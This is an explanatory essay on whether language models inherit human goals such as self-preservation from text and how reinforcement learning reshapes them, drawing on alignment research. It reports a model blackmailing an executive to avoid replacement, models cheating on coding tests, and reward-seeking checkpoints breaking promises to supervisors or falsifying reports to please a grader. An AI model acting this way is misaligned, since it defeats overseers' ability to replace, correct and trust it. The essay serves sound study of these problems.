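In people, hunger begins with signals from the body, and eating is rewarding. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents the idea that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, and that these teach different parts of the cortex what an animal needs to learn in its environment. A diary or a recipe contains only what people wrote while these signals were affecting them, not the signals themselves.

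Pretraining has only one training signal, the loss on next-token prediction. If engineers added a hunger signal to a model's input, pretraining would teach the model to ignore it unless it helped predict the text.

A model might therefore have any of three things:

- A representation of hunger, meaning a pattern of internal activity that stands for hunger and helps the model predict text about it.
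- The capacity to act hungry, for example by writing the lines of a starving sailor.
- A goal of getting food, which would steer the model's behaviour in many settings, including ones where nobody had asked it to play a hungry character.

Only the last is an inherited goal, and only if it came from the training text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) presume that language models represent hunger and fatigue, but observe that models acting as assistants rarely express such states outside role play. Chatbots also don't steer conversations towards food.

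Self-preservation is a harder case because developers can switch a chatbot off or replace it, and people write a great deal about trying not to die.

### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Suppose a woman smells smoke in her hotel and runs outside. Most people would say that she wants to live. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't establish this. They describe a person as a combination of two things. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner turns those numbers into behaviour:

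behaviour = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only the behaviour. If the planner could be anything, every possible reward function fits, because some planner will turn it into what the person did. In the hotel, at least three explanations work:

| Explanation | Reward for leaving | Reward for staying | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent planner who values survival | 1 | −1 | Takes the higher number | Leaves |
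| Perverse planner with the opposite value | −1 | 1 | Takes the lower number | Leaves |
| Fixed habit with no value | 0 | 0 | Leaves whatever the numbers are | Leaves |

Watching her in more fires would not help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. In practice, seeing her leave a flooded building could rule out a habit of leaving only burning ones, but someone could always propose a broader habit that covers floods too.

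Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Explaining the behaviour as a habit is close to the simplest option possible, because it needs only a description of the behaviour and a reward function that is always zero.

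They argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than that, because it has to specify all of a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the wrong explanations.

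People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what behaviour is roughly sensible, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation.

Writers help a language model learn about human motives by stating their assumptions. Novels explain that characters flee because they are afraid of dying, so a model can learn to give the usual explanation and so represent the motive. But representing the motive doesn't determine what produces the model's own output. If a sentence reads "She smelled smoke and ran for the exit", the loss on the last word depends only on the probability the model gave to "exit". One network might predict the word by representing the woman's wish to live, and another by relying on which words usually follow "smoke" and "ran". If both give "exit" the same probability,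 pretraining doesn't favor either network.

The same problem comes up when people interpret a model. A chatbot that pleads with its user not to switch it off might be trying to survive, or it might be continuing a familiar kind of scene. But Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only behaviour, and researchers can examine and alter a network's internal activity much more easily than a person's.

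### Four views of imitation

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues warned in 2025 that imitating people could pass on drives such as self-preservation. This is plausible because characters in text, from thrillers to war memoirs and hospital diaries, nearly always try to stay alive, whatever else they want. Models can work out a rare grammatical construction from related ones, so they might also extract a general rule about survival from these cases. But the rule in the text is about people and animals, and a model can use it to predict their behavior without applying it to itself.

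Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks language models imitate in a way that people don't. *Foom & Doom 2* calls it "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When a woman predicts what her friend will say, she predicts sounds, and to say the same thing herself she has to turn that prediction into movements of her tongue and lips. A language model can use its prediction of the next word directly as its next word. It could therefore reproduce kind behaviour without having whatever makes people kind.

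In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes says that evolution kept people from being ruthless by giving them social instincts. He thinks language models are not ruthless by default either, because they imitate people who have those instincts. He doubts that this would last if models had to make discoveries far beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they develop new sciences as people did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks they would have to judge ideas by what achieves their aims. He thinks the influence of human text would then fade century by century.

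A commenter on the essay objected that people have made such discoveries without becoming ruthless, because they kept their social instincts. If models had copied something like those instincts, they might keep them too. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process that turned one into the other. So the two disagree partly about how much of a person a model can imitate.

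Sutton denies that language models have any real goals. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. When Patel suggested that a model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton answered that this is "not a substantive goal", because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. He accepted that a model working on mathematics problems is in some way given the goal of finding a proof.

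A model's predictions don't change the text during pretraining. But this only describes the training target, and a trained system can end up with goals that weren't part of its training target. Natural selection, for example, favoured animals that reproduced, and it produced animals that want sugar. A model's words also have effects once somebody reads them or a program carries them out.

The fourth view is that text gives a model a large cast of characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this older idea, sometimes called the simulator view, in *The Persona Selection Model*. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any training as an assistant, continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent David's ambition, but it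 didn't need any ambition of its own. On this view, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

Some odd behaviour supports the idea that models pick up human traits and goals from text. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude model, which ran a vending machine business, promised to deliver goods to a customer in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeovers. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged this goal, so the model probably took it from writing about AI.

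On this view, goals belong to characters, but Bengio's worry still applies. An Assistant modelled on people could act to preserve itself because people do. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of an AI system's goals. At one extreme, the network could have alien goals of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

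### Preferences, and whose they are

If a model has goals, its choices should be consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

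For each model, they then looked for values that would explain its choices. Each outcome gets an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the parrot has an average value of 2, another outcome has 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

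The formula fitted larger models better, and these models also contradicted themselves less. A model choosing at random between each pair of outcomes would have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three. For the largest models, this happened less than 1% of the time. In a separate test with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer they valued most in over 60% of cases.

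Some of the models' preferences look human. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. People tend to mind an extra month's wait much more when they could have the money today than when they would already be waiting 59 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed this pattern. A program has no living expenses, so it probably picked up the pattern from people.

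Other preferences are harder to trace to anything people say they want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

Larger models also had more similar values to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause, but they did not test this by training models on different text. Developers also train their assistants to behave in broadly similar ways, which could make their values more similar too.

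It is harder to tell whose preferences these are. To compare the models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as each of more than 30 political figures and groups, and its answers clearly separated the left from the right. Llama did not hold all these opposing views as its own goals, so a model can produce an organised set of preferences for a character, and the preferences it gives as an assistant might be another such set. Making it answer "A" or "B" also guarantees a ranking, even if the ranking affects nothing else the model does.

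Marks and colleagues tried to detect preferences outside the Assistant character. They wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and set one task for heads and another for tails. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. In one version, heads meant a calculation about dice and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%.

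The experiment used 50 versions of a coin-flip question, made from five tasks the model liked and five it disliked. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the preferred result a substantially higher probability. Before its training as an assistant, the same model usually gave each result about 50%. It had already trained on an enormous amount of human text by then, so that text had not made it give the preferred result a higher probability.

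This is evidence against a strong inherited goal, but only for the kinds of task tested. Developers specifically train assistants to refuse requests like poisoning a city's water, so a model without that training might have no preference about those requests but still have preferences about other things.

### Emotions and the threat of replacement

Emotions are closely linked to goals, since fear makes people avoid danger and anger makes them confront those who wrong them. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something similar inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, recorded its internal activity as it processed them, and averaged the activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from each of these, and called the result an emotion vector, a direction in the network's activity that represents one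 emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When only the dose changed in a user's message about taking a painkiller for back pain, activity along the vectors changed with it.

To see whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers gave the model choices between 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They gave each activity an Elo score, the type of rating used for chess players. On the usual scale, the difference between two scores predicts how often the first activity wins:

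probability of choosing the first = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

They then added an emotion vector to the network's activity while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the model had previously chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". So the vectors influence choices as well as descriptions of feelings.

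The model had similar preferences before its training as an assistant, except that it disliked harmful tasks more afterwards. Much of the ranking therefore came from pretraining. This is compatible with the coin experiment, where the model was continuing somebody else's words rather than answering as an assistant about what it would prefer.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested behaviour under threat. In their scenario, an AI system called Alex reads company emails and learns that a new system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive with authority over the change, is having an affair. The scenario tests whether Alex will use the affair to blackmail him.

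| Change to the network's activity | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

The changes were small, about 5% of the typical size of the network's activity. The researchers had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

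This looks like a human pattern, since desperate people also do things they would normally reject. It is weaker evidence that the model inherited a human drive to survive. The emails present Alex with a threat, a victim, a secret and a deadline, as a thriller might, and a model that predicts how such stories continue might choose blackmail without valuing its own existence. The "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more often on programming tests that it could not pass honestly, where nothing threatened to replace it, so the vector seems to push the model towards extreme measures in general.

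A model might also resist replacement because being replaced could stop it from finishing a task. That reason would apply even if it had learned nothing about death from people. One could separate the two explanations by telling the model that its replacement will do the task better. A model whose only goal was to get the task done should then accept replacement, while one with an inherited drive to survive would still resist. Repeating the test with different tasks and less dramatic emails would show whether the resistance extends beyond one kind of story.

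When researchers raised the possibility that Anthropic would stop offering the model, the version without assistant training replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The finished version said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". These are single answers, but if models simply inherited the fear of death from human text, the earlier version should have expressed it too. Its reply sounds like what older chatbots said about themselves in conversations that are common on the web.

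### Changing the text about AI

The most direct test of inheritance is to change the text and retrain the model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with writing about AI. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they filtered out most material about AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

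The test had 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals their developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The harmful option always had some appeal for an AI with its own aims, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers based 2,671 of the situations on articles and similar sources, and wrote their artificial documents around these. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and held them back to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered.

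The models gave these answers before any training as assistants:

| Training text | Harmful choice, article questions | Harmful choice, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. A model with no preference either way would score about 50%, so a score of 51% is little evidence that the bad examples taught the model to seek power or avoid shutdown.

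The effect of the good examples also persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models as assistants in the same way and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model given ordinary text then chose the harmful option for 34% of the article questions, while the model given good examples chose it for 9%.

Pretraining is expensive, so each model came from a single training run. Some of the smaller differences could therefore be due to chance, though the drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large for that. Adding the good examples reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%.

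A model can learn a behaviour from descriptions of it, without seeing it demonstrated. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained on statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When researchers later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its extra training had contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The artificial documents may have worked similarly, by giving the model information about what AI systems do.

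If so, the test mainly measures what the models expect an AI character to choose. Tice and colleagues accept that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over a long task, and their models were too small for a more realistic test. The results show that text can change how a model plays an AI character across thousands of situations, but not that the model would pursue the same aims when it had to plan and act for itself.

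The filtered model also provides evidence about whether models inherit human goals, although this was not its purpose. It still trained on a huge amount of writing by and about people who protect their lives, money and reputations. If models automatically gave those motives to an AI character, the filtered model should have chosen the self-serving option about as often as the model trained on ordinary text. It did so less often, which suggests that some of the ordinary model's self-serving choices came from writing about AI. With few examples of AI to draw on, the filtered model may have answered as a decent person would, since human text also contains plenty of decent people.

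A model could inherit human motives from stories about machines. Writers often give fictional AI systems a fear of death or a desire for revenge, perhaps because they know those motives from people. A model could learn from such stories that AI systems want to survive, even if it never applied what it knew about human survival to itself.

To test whether a model has inherited a human drive, researchers would have to vary the text about people and keep the text about AI the same. For example, they could swap stories about characters who fight to stay alive for stories about characters who accept death calmly, then see how models trained on the new text respond to being replaced. Removing the drive from the text entirely would be much harder, since even someone writing a flood warning assumes that readers want to live.

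## What does training after the text stage do to those goals?

After pretraining, developers train today's chatbots on chosen examples and then with reinforcement learning. Either stage could strengthen, weaken or replace a goal that came from text.

### Chosen examples and rewards

Training on chosen examples works much like pretraining. Developers collect conversations in which an assistant answers well and train their model to predict those answers. People or another model often write the answers for this purpose. If the assistant in the examples often admits ignorance, the model becomes more likely to answer "I don't know". The model still imitates text, but developers have chosen that text for the behaviour it shows.

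In reinforcement learning, the model produces the material itself. With one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose a model writes four programs and only one passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the successful program has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful program and lowers the probability of those in the other three.

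This calculation doesn't compare the attempts with human writing or take into account how the successful program passed. The model becomes more likely to use the same approach on similar problems, whether it solved the problem or wrote the expected answers straight into the program. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists writing in the expected answers among the things that current models routinely do to score well.

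Reinforcement learning can also produce aims that nobody intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward during training as looking for the coin, and the program learned to run right instead.

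How far reinforcement learning moves a model away from its training text depends partly on what that text contains. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested models in a game where a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. Before reinforcement learning, the models mixed the two choices much as they were mixed in the training text. Afterwards, they moved towards the better choice in each situation. When the text showed a switch in one of every 23 decisions, models learned to switch in nine out of ten runs with small groups of attempts. When switches were too rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key and did more harm than good.

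### A character or an appetite for reward?

The character hypothesis is that later training selects one of the many human-like characters a model learned from text, and sharpens it. A model rewarded for admitting mistakes would become more like a person who admits mistakes, and its other habits would shift to match. Its goals would be human goals, because they would come with the character.

The alternative, the reward hypothesis, is that reinforcement learning gives the model new aims based on whatever earns reward. The model would still get most of its knowledge from text, including its knowledge of people, but reward would determine what it uses that knowledge for.

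The hypotheses make different predictions when reward conflicts with human norms. Suppose a model has promised its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. On the character hypothesis, an honest character keeps the promise and reports that it failed, whatever the grader (the program or model that scores the answers) rewards. If training has often rewarded broken promises, the model should become a dishonest character and sometimes lie even when lying earns no reward.

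Under the reward hypothesis, the model keeps or breaks the promise depending on which it expects to score higher, honesty or a finished task. Changing its beliefs about the grader should therefore change its behaviour, even if the rest of the situation stays the same.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the character hypothesis is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a chatbot trained on harmful advice about car repairs might recommend fraud to a user who wants to make money quickly. A person who knowingly gives dangerous advice about brakes is probably untrustworthy about money too, and human writing contains plenty of evidence about which faults go together. The reward hypothesis doesn't explain this case, because the training involved no reward.

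In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the effect is uneven. They recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after that training. This worked both for models that had only been pretrained and for models trained to follow instructions, so some of the pattern was in place before the models saw the bad examples.

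They also measured how narrow training changed the activity. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the test questions, which suggests the training made one fairly general change. They tried different learning schedules but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere.

These findings fit the idea that training selects something already in the model, but it could be selecting a general tendency to give bad answers rather than a character. Such a tendency might also explain why the harm is uneven, since a thoroughly dishonest person would presumably be dishonest about most things.

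Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. Højmark and colleagues cite research in which training models to cheat openly for reward, known as reward hacking, made them behave worse in unrelated situations. One remedy is inoculation prompting, which reduces the conflict between what developers ask for and what they reward, for instance by telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. The character hypothesis naturally explains why this helps, because cheating with permission doesn't make someone a dishonest person. But some unwanted behaviour can remain.

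### Whose side does the model take?

The best evidence for the reward hypothesis comes from a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Højmark and colleagues studied four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

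*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model answered 4. Such examples are hard to interpret because a capable model may treat the prompt as a test. One model chose what users wanted, reasoning that graders would reward it for siding with users.

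The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They generated thousands of artificial articles, memos and papers about what different parties preferred. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI systems behaved, so the models couldn't simply imitate an AI that obeyed its grader. The measure was:

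gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party prefers them

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero. The other party is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and then use them to please the user.

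Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style, all six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law), and both directions of preference within each pairing. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

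They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table gives the rate at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
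| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, the model came under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. The gap was again small early in the run and large late in the run.

The late checkpoint's behaviour is hard to attribute to either an honest character or a dishonest one. An honest character shouldn't break 87% of its promises, and a habitual liar shouldn't become reliable when it learns that a grader likes honesty. In the coding results, a model that changes its quotation marks to suit its grader isn't acting on a moral view it learned from people, because no human norm favours single quotation marks over double ones in a program.

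But human writing also describes people who care most about getting good marks. A student who writes whatever the examiner likes would behave much as the late checkpoint did, and reinforcement learning might have selected that character from the ones in the text. The tendency rose during training, which shows that reward strengthened it. We can't tell whether reward also created it, because the earliest checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning.

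The definition of reward-seeking also doesn't specify the model's final goal. A model might value a high score for its own sake, or it might seek one to protect another goal, for example because it expects developers to retrain it if it scores badly. That other goal could have come from human text. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The method passed most of its checks. The researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to its having learned its role poorly. They also tested models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat for reward. On the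 comprehension feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Reward-seeking may not grow during reinforcement learning in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too limited to produce the effect. The evidence for the trend so far comes mainly from a single run of one model on coding tasks.

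### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reward can spread a trait without anyone intending it. Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, with a model's outputs as the population. If attempts become more common in proportion to their reward, the equation reduces to:

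change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 60%, perhaps because thinking about the grader helps the model notice what the tests require. The average reward is then 0.64 and the covariance is 0.032, so the share of attempts that include such thinking rises by 0.05, to 25%. If the success rates stayed the same, it would reach about 82% after ten rounds. (These figures are invented.)

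*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes a toy experiment with a model that is just a table of probabilities. Traits that went along with success became more common even though the reward never depended on them, and traits that went along with failure became rarer. A trait that never appeared could not spread in this model, but it can in a neural network, because different situations share the same weights. In the game with the key and hammer, one model never tried the hammer under a particular rule during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

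In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a related framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. To see how this could happen, suppose each successful use of a strategy multiplies its strength by 1.01, and training lasts 1,000 rounds. In a single environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards both grow by a factor of about 21,000, so whichever was stronger at the start stays ahead. If developers divide the rounds among 100 environments, each local trick gets ten rounds and grows by about 10%. The general habit helps in all 1,000 rounds and still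 grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it can overtake the tricks even if it started at one ten-thousandth of their strength.

*Physics of RL* develops the idea in a more careful toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to dominate, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

The starting point still matters in these models, and it depends heavily on human text. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which an early advantage grows. A model that already tends to act conscientiously might earn its first rewards that way and become more conscientious. The character hypothesis could then be right about early training, and the reward hypothesis could be right about a long, varied run. So far this is mostly theory, since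 real graders and environments are much messier than those in the calculations.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can pick up a goal from text that shows it, as when a character flees a fire or an author praises loyalty. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick one up from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that they told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

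Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in a version of Google's Gemma 3. The teacher and the student have to start from the same base model, which rules out most comparisons with human writers. The effect therefore gives little reason to think that a timid accountant's spreadsheets could make a language model timid.

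A very simple network shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose it makes a prediction by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The teacher has the same weights as the student, plus a small change that gives it the trait. On any sequence of numbers, the two predictions differ only because of that change. When the student takes a training step to match the teacher, it moves in the direction of the trait by an amount that follows this rule:

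movement towards the trait ∝ (teacher's prediction − student's prediction)²

A square can't be negative, so no step moves the student away from the trait, whatever the numbers mean. If the student had started with different weights, those weights would have caused most of the difference between the predictions, and a step could have moved the student toward the trait or away from it.

A human writer and a language model share no starting weights. The accountant's fear might still affect the spreadsheet in ways a model can detect, such as a habit of overestimating costs, but the model would then be learning from an ordinary pattern in the text. Subliminal learning therefore gives no reason to think that pretraining passes on human drives that leave no such pattern. Subliminal learning matters more when developers train a model on examples written by a closely related model, such as an earlier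 version of itself.

Even between models, the effect may be less general than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to the network. The paper studies open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

### What a training history can show

Pretraining favours whatever helps predict human writing, and reinforcement learning then favours whatever correlates with reward. Both usually favour correct grammar. Pretraining also favours hedging if writers hedge, but reinforcement learning with a grader that accepts only definite answers will reduce it.

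Training on text and training on reward can affect self-preservation differently. Representing the wish to live helps a model predict stories. But when the model works on a mathematics problem, usually nobody is threatening to switch it off, so attempts in which it tries to survive earn no more reward than the others. The covariance between trying to survive and reward is then zero, and training on reward doesn't strengthen the wish. On a task that lasts for hours, where an interruption means failure, avoiding interruption could earn more reward, and training would then strengthen the habit.

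Training on human text is good evidence that a model can represent a human goal and act it out. It is much weaker evidence that the model has the goal, because that also depends on which behaviour later training rewarded. Even a complete record of the rewards would leave some doubt. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that training determines a model's actions more closely than its motives, since different motives can produce the same rewarded action. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself, and that they carry different risks.

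Researchers also cannot yet infer a system's goals from its training. The field lacked a principled account of how training history affects behaviour in unfamiliar settings, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 new environments.

Comparing saved copies of a model from each stage of training would help show where a goal came from. If the model resisted shutdown in many settings straight after pretraining, and just as strongly after reinforcement learning, human text would be the likely source. If the resistance appeared only during reinforcement learning, the idea might still have come from text, but reward would better explain why the model acts on it.
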